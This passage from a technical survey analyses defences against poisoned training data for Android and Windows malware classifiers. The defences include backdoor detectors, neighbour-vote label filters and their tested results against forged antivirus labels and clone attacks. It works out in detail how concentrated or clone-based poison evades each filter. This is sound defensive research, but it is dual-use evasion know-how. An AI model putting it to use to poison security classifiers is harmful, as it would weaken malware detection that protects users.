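Similar samples take more cuts to separate, but this helps clones avoid detection only if several of them land in the same subset. With 100 clones among 32,000 training samples, a subset of 256 would contain 0.8 clones on average. The clones would therefore score about the same as the program they imitate, which is enough to avoid detection if that program is an ordinary app.

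When fitted to the whole training set, these four detectors should do no better than chance against a bulk attack, unless the threshold for deletion depends on the label. Koh and colleagues compute the SVD and neighbour scores without labels but delete the top 5% of each class, so each sample's threshold does depend on its label. Suppose malware comes in families of near-copies, so that only 5% of malware samples but 20% of benign apps are more than a certain distance from their fifth neighbour. A filter that used this distance as its threshold for malware would delete about 20% of the benign apps falsely labelled as malware. If benign apps were the more tightly packed class, these forged samples would be less likely to be deleted than genuine malware.

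The same detectors would have a better chance of catching forged samples if they were fitted to the malware class alone. To escape detection, a forged sample would then have to lie near malware, fit malware's main directions of variation or fall inside malware's boundary. But a class with many small families contains many genuine outliers, and because only a few samples are deleted, the detectors could remove these instead of the forged ones.

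### Scores taken from a trained network

The next three detectors come from research on backdoors. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a fixed pattern, called a trigger, to some training samples so that the model learns to associate it with a chosen class. The attacker can later add the trigger to other inputs so that the model assigns them to that class. All three detectors first train a neural network on the untrusted data. They then describe each sample by its representation R(x), usually the values in the network's last hidden layer, and analyse each class separately.

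*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) starts from the idea that a poisoned network puts genuine and backdoored samples in the same class for different reasons. Activation clustering takes the representations of all samples with one label, reduces them to a few dimensions and divides them into two groups with k-means. That algorithm chooses the groups so that samples lie as close as possible to the average of their own group. One way to judge the division is the silhouette score, which for each sample is

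(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

Here a is the sample's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the other group. A high average score suggests two distinct populations, one of which may be poisoned.

K-means returns two groups whether or not the data are poisoned, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared silhouette scores for clean image sets and sets containing backdoored images. The ranges overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than the backdoored ones. In a malware class, the two groups could easily be two large types of malware. Forged samples would form a separate group only if there were many of them and the network still represented them as benign. A network that had memorised their false labels might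 place them among the malware.

Spectral signatures look for one direction instead of two groups. Tran, Li and Madry introduced the method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) lists its steps. For each label y, the defender computes the average representation R_y, subtracts it from every sample's representation, and uses SVD to find the direction v_y in which the results vary most. The score is the squared deviation along that direction:

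s(x, y) = ((R(x) − R_y) · v_y)²

Looking for unusual samples along the direction in which a class varies most works if the poisoned samples cause that variation. Suppose they form a share p of the class and their average lies a distance d from the average of the rest. The gap then adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If the genuine samples vary little along that line, this term has to exceed their largest variance in any other direction.

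The condition is hard to meet for forged labels. Lan and colleagues' larger experiment had a class of about 16,000 malware samples. In a class of that size, with d measured in standard deviations of the class's largest natural variation, d must be more than 3.3 if 10% of the class is forged, about 13 for 100 clones, and about 57 for five clones. Spectral signatures might therefore detect a large bulk attack but would almost certainly miss a small targeted one.

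In the original tests on images, the method removed many, and often all, of the poisoned samples and brought errors on triggered images to within 1% of the rate for a clean network. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) later tested it on poisoned images that lay close to the genuine images of their class. The researchers ran the method only on the class that contained the poisoned images and let it flag 135 images, though only 100 were poisoned. It found none of the 100 for most pairs of classes, and almost half in the best case.

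SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong and colleagues presented in 2021, deals with the problem of large natural variation. It estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of a class by methods that limit the influence of extreme samples, and then rescales the representations:

h(x) = Σ^(−1/2) (R(x) − μ)

After this step, genuine samples should vary by about the same amount in every direction, so even a modest extra variation caused by poison can stand out. The score is a weighted squared length,

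s(x) = h(x)ᵀ Q h(x) / trace(Q)

where the matrix Q gives more weight to directions in which the rescaled samples still vary too much. The method assumes that most of the class is clean and that the estimates of μ and Σ describe the clean part. Its results have been uneven. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean samples on a dataset of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on another image dataset, STL10, even though the researchers applied it only to the class under attack.

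Linear models, such as Drebin's original classifier, and random forests have no hidden layers. To use these three detectors with such a model, its builder would have to train a separate network or apply the calculations to the original features.

### Why coordinated samples look normal

These filters were designed to catch stray errors, but an attacker can place samples deliberately. Koh and colleagues use this to argue against filtering in general. They divide detectors roughly into two groups by how much a few added samples can change them, and propose a different way to evade each group.

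An attacker can get a few poisoned samples past some detectors by placing them close together. Detectors that measure the distance to neighbours can miss these samples because each one has close neighbours. Detectors that use SVD can miss them because a concentrated group can pull one of the leading directions towards itself, which lowers its own reconstruction error. Detectors that flag samples with a high training loss can miss them too, because fitting many identical points reduces a model's total loss more than fitting one isolated point.

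Centroid distance and the slab test are robust in that a small group of points can't move a class average far. But for the same reason, an attacker can predict which region the filter will accept and search it for the most damaging points.

Koh and colleagues proved that these two tactics do not conflict in certain circumstances, because the most damaging attack does not require points scattered all over the permitted region. Their theorem concerns a defender who deletes everything outside a fixed region and then trains a two-class linear SVM or a logistic regression, minimising the average training loss with the usual penalty on large weights. For each label, the permitted region has to be convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If some set of poisoned points leads this defender to a particular model, then the same number of points or fewer,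 placed at only two positions, one for each label, leads to the same model. The number of copies needed at a position may be a fraction, in which case a real attack can only approximate it.

The permitted region depends partly on the poison, because the defender fits the detector to data that include it. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect the region to change in the attacker's favour when the poisoned points are concentrated. A defender could delete repeated points, but they answer that the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy. AndroVenom's clones are also not exact copies, because each has a different extra string.

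In experiments by Koh and colleagues, the attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and the defender deleted the most anomalous 5% of each class. They ran five filters separately and counted an attack as successful only if it worked against all of them. Error rates rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. Their first attack also raised the error rate on pictures of dogs and fish from 1% to 8%, but barely raised it on handwritten ones and sevens, which are easy to tell apart.

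Removing the neighbour and SVD filters would not have made that attack more effective, but the limit on centroid distance was essential to the defence. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past the filters, so filtering does stop an attacker who doesn't account for it.

### How much of this applies to forged antivirus labels

The tactic of concentration applies directly to forged labels. Anyone who can forge one label can make many variants of the same program, as Lan and colleagues do in their targeted attack. Koh and colleagues had a different aim, which was to raise the overall error rate.

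Staying inside the permitted region is much harder. Koh and colleagues' attacker chooses the features of each poisoned point, but a spoofer who leaves an app's features unchanged can't change its position. In a targeted attack, the clones must also lie near their target to have any effect. If the target is far on the benign side, its clones will have high slab scores in the malware class, and the attacker can't lower those scores without moving the clones away from the target. A target that resembles malware is easier to attack unnoticed. In a bulk attack, the spoofer could select benign apps that resemble malware, but these would probably do less damage than apps chosen for their effect on the classifier.

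*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off for models that predict numbers. Making a poisoned point less conspicuous weakens it, so the attacker needs more points. The paper's attack still got past existing defences without knowing which one the victim used, and in some cases the defended model performed worse than an undefended one. Needing more points may not hinder a spoofer much, because altering and uploading another file takes little effort.

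The two-point theorem applies only in part. It covers the original Drebin's linear SVM, but not the boosted trees, random forests and neural networks that Lan and colleagues also attacked. It requires points with both labels, but AndroVenom forges only malicious labels, and nobody has yet shown that Bi-Iocane can forge benign labels on VirusTotal. Drebin's features also break the convexity condition, because the midpoint of two vectors of zeros and ones usually contains values of one half, which no app can have. Koh and colleagues handle whole-number features by random rounding, but this spreads the points out and gets some of them caught.

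The attacker in that paper also knows the clean training set, the test set and the training procedure, an assumption chosen to test filters against the worst case. A stranger uploading files to VirusTotal has much less information, although an attacker with a specific target knows that test sample.

### Tests on malware and tabular data

Three studies have tested such filters on malware or ordinary tabular data, but against backdoors rather than forged labels, so their results may not apply to forged labels. A backdoor needs a trigger that many poisoned samples share, and label-blind detectors can find that shared pattern. The samples in AndroVenom's bulk attack share no such pattern in their features. Also, the poisoned samples in the two malware studies are benign programs with correct labels, so a class-wise detector has no false label to detect.

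Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, added a trigger to 6,000 benign Windows programs, 1% of the training set, so that malware with the same trigger would get past the classifier. Depending on the attack, the trigger used rare values, common values with little influence on the classifier, or combinations of values that already occur together in real benign programs. They then tried to remove the poisoned programs with an isolation forest, spectral signatures and HDBSCAN, a method that groups samples by density. Each filter used only the 32 features most important to the classifier, on the assumption that the defender knows the attacker will choose influential features.

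The table gives the number of poisoned samples removed, then the number of clean benign samples removed with them. LightGBM is a classifier made of boosted decision trees, and EmberNN is a neural network.

| Classifier | Trigger values | Isolation forest | Spectral signatures | HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Rare | 6,000 / 11,184 | 962 / 45,000 | 3,825 / 102,251 |
| LightGBM | Common, little influence | 6,000 / 11,480 | 961 / 44,999 | 3,372 / 93,430 |
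| LightGBM | Occurring together | 204 / 8,927 | 328 / 45,000 | 1,607 / 115,282 |
| EmberNN | Rare | 6,000 / 14,512 | 906 / 45,000 | 3,075 / 137,597 |
| EmberNN | Common, little influence | 6,000 / 15,362 | 906 / 45,000 | 2,499 / 125,460 |
| EmberNN | Occurring together | 175 / 13,289 | 904 / 45,000 | 1,610 / 120,401 |

The isolation forest removed every poisoned sample in four settings, along with 4% to 5% of the roughly 300,000 benign samples. In the other two settings, it removed about 3% of the poisoned samples, no better than random deletion. Spectral signatures did no better than chance in any setting, removing 15% of the benign samples and at most 16% of the poisoned ones. HDBSCAN did better than chance against some triggers, but it deleted about a third or more of the clean benign data every time.

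Removing poisoned samples restored the classifier's ability to detect malware with the trigger. In the first setting, LightGBM detected 59% of this malware before filtering and 99% after filtering with the isolation forest. Recovery did not depend only on how many samples were removed, though. In the last setting, EmberNN's detection rate rose from 85% to 97% after filtering with spectral signatures, even though more than 5,000 poisoned samples remained.

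The isolation forest's success also depended on the reduced set of features. With all features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned Windows programs, none of the poisoned Android apps and 12.5% of the poisoned PDF files. The Android trigger used 30 of about 545,000 features, so a cut on a randomly chosen feature would use one from the trigger about once in 18,000 cuts.

In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) examined why some triggers are much easier to find than others. They kept the trigger's features fixed and varied only their values. They trained LightGBM models on two collections of Windows programs, EMBER 2018 and part of EMBER 2024, with 1% of the data poisoned. Attack success is the share of the malware detected by a clean model that a poisoned model, trained without a filter, classifies as benign when the malware carries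 the trigger. The figures below are averages of three runs in which the attacker poisoned benign programs that resembled malware.

| Trigger values | Attack success, 2018 | Caught by isolation forest, 2018 | Attack success, 2024 | Caught by isolation forest, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 97.94% | 100% | 99.14% | 100% |
| Common, little influence | 98.87% | 99.71% | 99.04% | 100% |
| Higher than in 95% of samples | 93.74% | 6.33% | 92.73% | 29.09% |
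| Little influence, occurring together | 79.33% | 1.13% | 98.85% | 10.34% |
| Severi and colleagues' combined choice | 86.86% | 0% | 72.34% | 2.57% |
| Typical benign pattern | 42.66% | 0% | 67.19% | 0% |

An attacker can therefore avoid almost all detection and still have a strong attack. Some success rates varied widely between runs, and the 79.33% rate had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Success was lower throughout when the attacker picked benign programs at random, and on the 2024 data even rare values gave a success rate of only 15.74%. Utomo and colleagues changed only feature vectors and did not build working programs with these triggers.

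Utomo and colleagues report the same general pattern for the other two filters. Spectral signatures caught between 58.71% and 97.67% of the poison for the two most conspicuous choices of values, but at most 9.81% for the third and fourth rows of the table. Severi and colleagues also used 32 features and let the filter delete far more data, but their results were at chance level. Utomo and colleagues put their features on a common scale first, which may account for the difference. A failure of spectral signatures may therefore be due as much to how the data was prepared as to the method.

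The high detection rates in these studies are the results least relevant to forged labels, because they depend on many samples sharing unusual values, which AndroVenom's bulk attack doesn't produce. Clones share nearly all their values, but those values come from a real program and already occur together, as did those in the triggers that escaped detection.

Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) report an even clearer failure in *CatBack*, using data unrelated to malware. They poisoned 2% of the samples in several datasets and, unlike the other two teams, changed the labels of the poisoned samples. In the census dataset, 520 samples were poisoned, and the isolation forest flagged 520 samples that were all clean. In a much larger dataset about forest cover, 9,296 samples were poisoned, and it flagged 9,296 clean ones. Flagging the same number of samples at random would have caught about 10 poisoned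 samples in the census data and 186 in the forest cover data.

DBSCAN, an older density-based method, flagged 94 of the 520 poisoned census records and 14,204 of the 25,528 clean ones, so a clean record was about three times as likely to be flagged as a poisoned one. On the forest data it flagged 2,123 poisoned and 63,079 clean samples, which is somewhat better than chance. Spectral signatures failed in more than three-quarters of the cases, even though Tajalli and colleagues gave the detector the proportion of poisoned data.

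The isolation forest did worse than guessing because of how the attack was designed. When Tajalli and colleagues computed the trigger, they penalised distance from each feature's most common value, which made the poisoned samples more typical than the average clean sample. They also adjusted the trigger until a model trained on clean data assigned the altered samples to the target class. The features therefore agreed with the false label, whereas in AndroVenom's bulk attack they conflict with it.

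## Detectors that compare a label with the labels of its neighbours

A neighbour vote flags a sample when its label differs from the most common label among its k nearest samples. An app with a forged malware label should be flagged, because most similar apps are labelled benign. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) trace the idea to edited nearest neighbours, a 1972 method. Lan and colleagues used a recent version called Deep k-NN.

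### Deleting a sample or correcting its label

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, proposed Deep k-NN as a filter to run before training. It has five steps:

1. Turn every training sample into a point in a feature space. Peri and colleagues used the last hidden layer of a neural network.
2. For each sample, find the k other samples at the smallest straight-line distance.
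3. Find the commonest label among those k neighbours.
4. Keep the sample if its own label is the commonest or ties for first place. Otherwise leave it out.
5. Train the model on the samples that remain.

Drebin's features are zeros and ones, so the squared distance between two apps is the number of strings that only one of them contains. An app's nearest neighbours are therefore the apps that differ from it in the fewest strings.

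Dey and Islam write the same test as a score:

d(i) = (number of neighbours whose label differs from that of sample i) / k

With two labels, Deep k-NN deletes every sample whose score is above one half. The score can take only k + 1 values, so it ranks samples coarsely. In one of Dey and Islam's tests with k = 20, 396 of 50,000 images tied for the highest score.

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, correct the suspicious label instead of deleting the sample. If the share of the sample's k neighbours that have the most common label is at least η, a confidence threshold between 0.5 and 1, the sample receives that label; otherwise it keeps its own. The defender can repeat the procedure until no label changes. With two labels and an odd k, more than half the neighbours always have the most common label, so with a threshold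 of 0.5 the method relabels exactly the samples that Deep k-NN would delete.

Correcting a forged malicious label has an advantage over deleting the sample, because the sample is a real benign app and becomes a useful training example again. But relabelling genuine malware as benign does more harm than deleting it, because the model then trains on a false label instead of just losing one example. Paudice and colleagues acknowledge that their method can relabel genuine samples where the classes overlap, but they expect these errors to affect both classes about equally, which should limit the damage. That is doubtful for malware, since a small family surrounded by benign apps could have all its samples relabelled as benign while the apps around it kept their labels.

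### Results on images and flipped labels

Peri and colleagues designed their filter for clean-label attacks on image classifiers. In such an attack, somebody might alter pictures of frogs slightly, so that they still look like frogs but the network represents them much like one particular picture of an aeroplane. A model trained on them may then call that aeroplane a frog. The altered pictures are labelled correctly, but their labels conflict with those of nearby samples, as forged labels do.

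The first test used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and 16 sets of 50 poisoned images. With k = 5,000, the filter removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones, and none of the 16 attacks then succeeded. Deleting the images farthest from their class average removed 395 of the poisoned images, and a one-class SVM removed 168. The second test used 102 sets of five poisoned images, each set in a training set of about 500 images. With k = 50, the filter removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones. In both tests, the network that supplied the features was trained only on clean data, so the poison couldn't distort the distances.

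A recent retest was much less favourable. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, put 500 poisoned images into CIFAR-10 and again set k to 5,000. The vote found an average of only 19 to 219 of them, depending on the attack. Even so, the attacks succeeded in no more than 20% of trials after filtering. In the most extreme case, attack success fell from 75% to 10% after the vote removed an average of 19 poisoned images. Han and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the few images closest to the target contributed most to the attack, and the vote caught those.

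Han and colleagues also write that the vote "provides no advantages when labels themselves are manipulated". Experiments by Paudice and colleagues contradict this. The team took 100 training samples from each of three datasets (breast cancer records, handwritten ones and sevens, and spam) and let an attacker flip the labels that would most increase a linear classifier's error. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error rate rose to 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 times its normal level. Relabelling brought the error back to about normal on the cancer and spam data and slightly above normal on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse.

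These conditions favoured the defender, who had a small trusted dataset for choosing k. The attacker also tended to flip labels far from the boundary between the classes, where a wrong label is easy to notice. Paudice and colleagues left attacks with coordinated samples, which include clones, to future research.

### A calculation for scattered forgeries

The scattered forged labels of a bulk attack rarely support one another. Suppose a region of the feature space contains only benign apps, and a fifth of them, chosen at random, have forged malware labels. A forged sample survives the vote if most of its k neighbours also have forged labels:

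k = 3: 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

k = 11: the chance of at least six forged labels among eleven neighbours = 1.2%

A benign app with a correct label is as likely to be outvoted by its neighbours as one with a forged label is to survive the vote. Among 1,000 benign apps, 200 of them with forged labels, a vote with k = 3 would remove about 179 of the forged samples and 83 of the 800 genuine ones. With k = 11, it would remove about 198 forged samples and only nine genuine ones.

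One fifth is a realistic share for comparison with AndroVenom. Lan and colleagues say the bulk attack in their filter test poisoned 10% of the benign apps, but they give the number as 3,287, which is 10% of the whole training set and so about 20% of its benign half.

The outcome depends heavily on how pure the region is. The calculated figures below assume that the labels are mixed at random.

| Apps in the region | Share labelled malware | Forged samples that survive, k = 3 | Forged samples that survive, k = 11 |
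|---|---|---|---|
| All benign, a fifth with forged labels | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| All benign, two fifths with forged labels | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 30% genuine malware, a fifth of the benign apps with forged labels | 44% | 41% | 34% |

In the last row, the vote can't separate forged samples from genuine malware, because both have the same label and the same mixture of neighbours. With k = 11, it would remove 66% of each.

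A stricter confidence threshold protects genuine labels but leaves more forged ones in place. In the pure region with k = 11, a threshold of 0.8 requires nine of the 11 neighbours to agree. The relabelling method would then correct about 62% of the forged labels instead of 99%, and wrongly relabel about 0.002% of genuine apps instead of 1%.

### Clustered samples and the condition on k

Samples that lie close together and share a false label can make one another's labels look correct. Peri and colleagues therefore say that k, the number of neighbours compared, should be more than twice the number of poisoned samples. Each of n poisoned samples has at most n − 1 others among its neighbours, so when k exceeds 2n they can't form a majority, and samples with correct labels can outnumber them. In tests with five poisoned images, the filter's success began to level off at k = 10.

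The condition isn't sufficient, because the remaining neighbours must also have the correct label. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that their filter relies on poisoned samples lying among samples of the target's true class, as happened in the two attacks they tested, and warn that it may work less well otherwise. In the retest by Han and colleagues, k was ten times the number of poisoned images, yet the filter missed most of them.

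*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) tested the condition with a clean-label attack that arranges poisoned images so that the target is near their centre. The training set had 50 images from each of ten classes. The table gives the average number of poisoned images deleted and the share of attacks that still succeeded.

| k | Deleted out of 5 | Attack success with 5 | Deleted out of 10 | Attack success with 10 |
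|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 42.50% | – | 57.75% |
| 1 | 3.18 | 20.50% | 4.30 | 49.25% |
| 3 | 3.81 | 11.75% | 4.92 | 38.75% |
| 10 | 4.97 | 0% | 6.53 | 26.50% |
| 18 | 4.98 | 0% | 9.50 | 3.00% |
| 22 | 4.98 | 0% | 9.91 | 0.25% |

A vote among the k = 10 nearest neighbours stopped the attack that used five poisoned images, but more than a quarter of the attacks that used ten still succeeded. The ten-image attack failed almost completely only when k reached about 20. At the settings that stopped the attacks, most of the images the filter deleted were clean (about 21).

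Raising k stops working when there are too few correctly labelled samples to fill the neighbourhood. Aghakhani and colleagues found that when poisoned images outnumbered images of the target's true class, most of the poisoned images passed the vote and the attack still worked. They also chose flowers as targets, although the training set had no flower class. With k = 50, 66% of these attacks succeeded, whereas the same setting completely stopped attacks on targets that belonged to a class. Stopping the attacks on flowers required a k above 150, which deleted more than 70 images, 45 of them clean.

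Every app is either benign or malicious, but an unusual app may have few close relatives. Its next nearest neighbours may then be a mixture of distant benign apps and malware, and the malware would vote for the clones' false label.

### A calculation for clones

Lan and colleagues' Drebin clones normally lie much closer to one another than to unrelated apps. With 100 clones and k = 11, all eleven of a clone's nearest neighbours can be other clones, making the vote unanimous for the false label. If the genuine app is also in the training set, it is closer to the clone than the other clones are, and the vote is ten to one for the false label. Lan and colleagues explain the defence's weakness in the same way.

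With five clones and k = 11, at most four of a clone's neighbours are clones. The other seven are different apps, and the clone fails the vote if at least six of them are labelled benign. If each of the seven has a 10% chance of being labelled malware, the clone passes about 15% of the time. At 20%, it passes about 42% of the time. The five clones have almost the same neighbours, so they will usually all pass or all fail. With k = 3, five clones are enough for all of them to pass, because each clone's three nearest neighbours are also clones.

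The vote can also lead a detector to reject the correct label of the app under attack. If the genuine app is in the training set and has 100 clones, its eleven nearest neighbours are all clones labelled as malware. Deep k-NN would then delete the genuine app and keep the clones. The relabelling method would label the genuine app as malware, which is what the attacker wants the trained model to do.

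Lan and colleagues used 100 clones in their filter test and tried values of k from 1 to 15, then reported results for 3 and 11, where the attack had succeeded least often. Peri and colleagues' condition would have required k to exceed 200. The test therefore couldn't show whether a much larger neighbourhood would have exposed the clones.

### Why k can't simply be raised above 200

Each malware family in Lan and colleagues' collection has 100 to 114 samples. They used 80% of the data for training, which leaves about 80 to 91 samples per family. If k is 201, a sample from a family of 80 has at most 79 neighbours from its own family, but a majority requires 101. Even with all 79, at least 22 of the other 122 neighbours must also be labelled malware, or the filter deletes a correctly labelled sample.

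The binary label helps here, because malware from any other family counts in the sample's favour. A family that lies among other malware won't be flagged however large k becomes, but some malware resembles ordinary software, and a family that lies among benign apps can still be flagged. The binary label also helps the attacker, because any malware near the clones counts in their favour too. With 100 clones and k = 201, two such neighbours are enough to keep a clone from being flagged.

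A short calculation shows why no value of k solves this. Suppose n samples with malware labels lie close together, and a share r of the other apps around them is also labelled malware. Each sample has n − 1 votes from its own group and, on average, r(k − n + 1) from outside it. The filter deletes the group when these votes come to less than k/2. If r is below one half, that means

k > 2(n − 1)(1 − r) / (1 − 2r)

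| Share of surrounding apps labelled malware (r) | k must exceed this to delete 100 clones | k above this deletes a genuine family of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 198 | 158 |
| 10% | 223 | 178 |
| 20% | 264 | 211 |
| 30% | 347 | 277 |
| 40% | 594 | 474 |

In every row, a k large enough to remove the clones also removes the family. The vote uses only labels and distances, so it cannot distinguish a tight group of clones from a small malware family. A real family is probably more spread out, with other apps between its members, and could be removed at an even smaller k. The amount of genuine malware a defender would lose depends on how many families lie among benign apps.

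Peri and colleagues recommend a k of one to two times the size of the largest class. A smaller neighbourhood may contain only a tight cluster of poisoned samples, and a larger one includes too many samples from competing classes. This advice suits data with many classes. In CIFAR-10, each of the ten classes has 5,000 training images, but in Lan and colleagues' training set the larger class has about 16,600 of the 32,900 apps, so the recommended k ranges from half the training set to more than all of it. If k included every other sample, the vote would always favour the larger class and the filter would delete the whole smaller class.

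Peri and colleagues found that the vote became less reliable when the target's true class had less than about 70% as many samples as the others. They solved this by copying samples of the smaller class until the classes were equal, but this advice would fail in a collection with ten times as many benign apps as malware. The balanced collection would hold ten copies of each sample labelled malware, including the forged ones. With k = 11, nine of a sample's neighbours would be copies of itself, so the filter could never delete anything labelled malware.

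A defender doesn't know how many clones there are, so they have to choose k from the data. Dey and Islam tested three rules for choosing k without knowing which labels were false, using an attack that changed only the labels of CIFAR-10 images. One rule gave k = 1 for both pairs of classes and ranked the false labels much worse than the best k would have. Each of the other two rules came close to the best k in some cases, but which did better depended on the classes and on how many samples the defender was willing to delete.

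### Comparing a near and a wider neighbourhood

Checking the majority label at two neighbourhood sizes may reveal a cluster that a single vote misses. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) look for a sample whose nearest m neighbours mostly have one label while its nearest 2m mostly have the other. They designed this test for an attack that places a tight group of wrongly labelled samples near the middle of the opposite class. That description also fits clones around a typical benign app reasonably well.

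On two image datasets with 20% poison, the test found 98% to 100% of the poisoned samples, but 38% to 45% of the images it flagged were genuine, even though Gulciftci and Gursoy had chosen the best setting for each dataset. They attribute the false alarms to genuine samples near the boundary between the classes, where the majority label can easily change as the neighbourhood grows.

The neighbourhood size still has to match the cluster size. By calculation, 100 clones among purely benign apps win the near vote and lose the wider one only if m is between 100 and 197, and five clones do so only if m is 5, 6 or 7. With m = 11, the five clones would lose both votes, so the test would find no difference and keep them, although an ordinary vote with k = 11 would delete them.

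Using two distances can separate clones from a genuine family where one distance can't. Among purely benign apps, an m between 181 and 197 would flag 100 clones but not a genuine family of 80 to 91 samples, because the family would lose both votes. An attacker could avoid being flagged by making 80 clones instead of 100.

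## What happened when filters were tested on forged antivirus labels

Two teams have tested defences against forged antivirus labels. Lan and colleagues tested a neighbour vote on Android apps poisoned with AndroVenom, and Yang and colleagues tested six other defences on Windows programs altered with Bi-Iocane. Both found that the defences mostly fail to stop a targeted attack. The neighbour vote also badly damaged some classifiers even when the data was not poisoned.

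### How Lan and colleagues set up their experiment

The collection held about 41,000 apps from September 2022 to April 2023. Lan and colleagues trained the classifier on a random 80% of them and tested it on the rest. They did this for ten random splits and averaged the results.

The tests covered five combinations of features and classifier. Three used Drebin's features, with a linear SVM, gradient-boosted trees (a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it) and a neural network. The other two used MaMaDroid's and MalScan's features, each with a random forest, which combines many independently trained trees.

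In the bulk attack, Lan and colleagues relabelled randomly chosen benign apps as malware. The percentages of forged labels are out of the whole training set, so at 10%, about a fifth of the benign apps have a false label and about one in six malware labels is forged. At 20%, two fifths of the benign apps have a false label.

The TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is hard to measure precisely in an experiment of this size. Each test set has about 4,150 benign apps, so an FPR of 0.1% allows about four false alarms, and the TPR depends on the scores of a handful of benign apps. The neural network's TPR without any poison had a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points across the ten splits. The boosted trees averaged 85.2% in the bulk experiment and 88.2% in the targeted one, although both figures describe the same classifier on unpoisoned data with no filter, so differences of a few points at this FPR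 mean little. An FPR of 1% allows about 41 false alarms and gives steadier figures.

### Damage from the bulk attack

The table gives the average TPR, in per cent, for different shares of forged labels in the training set.

| Features and classifier | FPR | None | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear SVM | 1% | 92.4 | 91.4 | 86.5 | 74.6 | 57.3 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 1% | 96.5 | 96.0 | 95.1 | 94.1 | 91.3 |
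| Drebin, neural network | 1% | 90.3 | 88.3 | 77.7 | 56.6 | 46.7 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 1% | 85.8 | 85.0 | 84.7 | 83.5 | 80.5 |
| MalScan, random forest | 1% | 88.4 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 81.6 |
| Drebin, linear SVM | 0.1% | 60.1 | 56.9 | 48.1 | 39.7 | 23.4 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 0.1% | 85.2 | 83.9 | 78.1 | 76.8 | 71.8 |
| Drebin, neural network | 0.1% | 54.9 | 43.3 | 14.7 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
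| MaMaDroid, random forest | 0.1% | 60.0 | 56.4 | 53.0 | 50.1 | 40.8 |
| MalScan, random forest | 0.1% | 67.8 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 62.8 | 56.2 |

The choice of classifier matters more than the choice of features. With 10% forged labels and an FPR of 1%, the detection rate fell by 34 percentage points for the neural network and 18 for the linear SVM, but only about two for the three tree-based classifiers. The papers' term "denial of service" fairly describes what happened to the neural network, but not to the tree-based classifiers, which still detected between 80% and 91% of the malware at the same FPR when 40% of the benign apps had false labels.

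Lan and colleagues write in their introduction that poisoning 1% of the training set can lower performance by 15% when few false alarms are allowed. The large experiment doesn't show this. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate fell by 11.6 points for the neural network and by 1.3 to 3.6 points for the other four classifiers, which is within the variation between splits.

At a fixed TPR of 95%, forging 20% of the labels raised the Drebin classifiers' FPR from 2.1% to 13.9% for the neural network, from 1.7% to 12.0% for the linear SVM and from 0.6% to 3.0% for the boosted trees. In a scan of 10,000 benign apps, the neural network would raise about 1,390 false alarms instead of 210.

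Lan and colleagues think the boosted trees withstand the forged labels because each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, which dilutes the effect of those labels. That explanation is incomplete, since each tree is also trained to "correct" its predecessors' right answers on apps with false labels. The neural network may be vulnerable for a simpler reason. It went through the training data 5,000 times, which is probably enough to memorise many individual false labels.

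An earlier test with only 1,000 apps showed larger effects. Eight forged labels among 800 training apps lowered the neural network's TPR by 20.4 points at an FPR of 0.1%. This is weak evidence of how much damage eight forged labels do, because each test set had only about 100 benign apps, so an FPR of 0.1% allowed no false alarms, and the network's TPR had a standard deviation of 28 points.

A bulk attack on a large collection would take a lot of work. An attacker would have to get more than 3,000 altered apps past VirusTotal's engines and into one victim's data to poison 10% of Lan and colleagues' training set.

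### Damage from a few clones

A targeted attack takes far fewer files. Lan and colleagues tried as few as five TikTok clones, or 0.015% of the training set.

At a false positive rate of 1%, five clones made the linear SVM, the boosted trees and both random forests misclassify the genuine app on all ten splits. The neural network misclassified it on eight. As the number of clones increased, the attack's success rate against the neural network varied between 70% and 100% with no clear trend.

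The results varied much more at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. Lan and colleagues used only Drebin's features in tests with more than 100 clones.

| Features and classifier | 5 clones | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear SVM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 0 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
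| Drebin, neural network | 60 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
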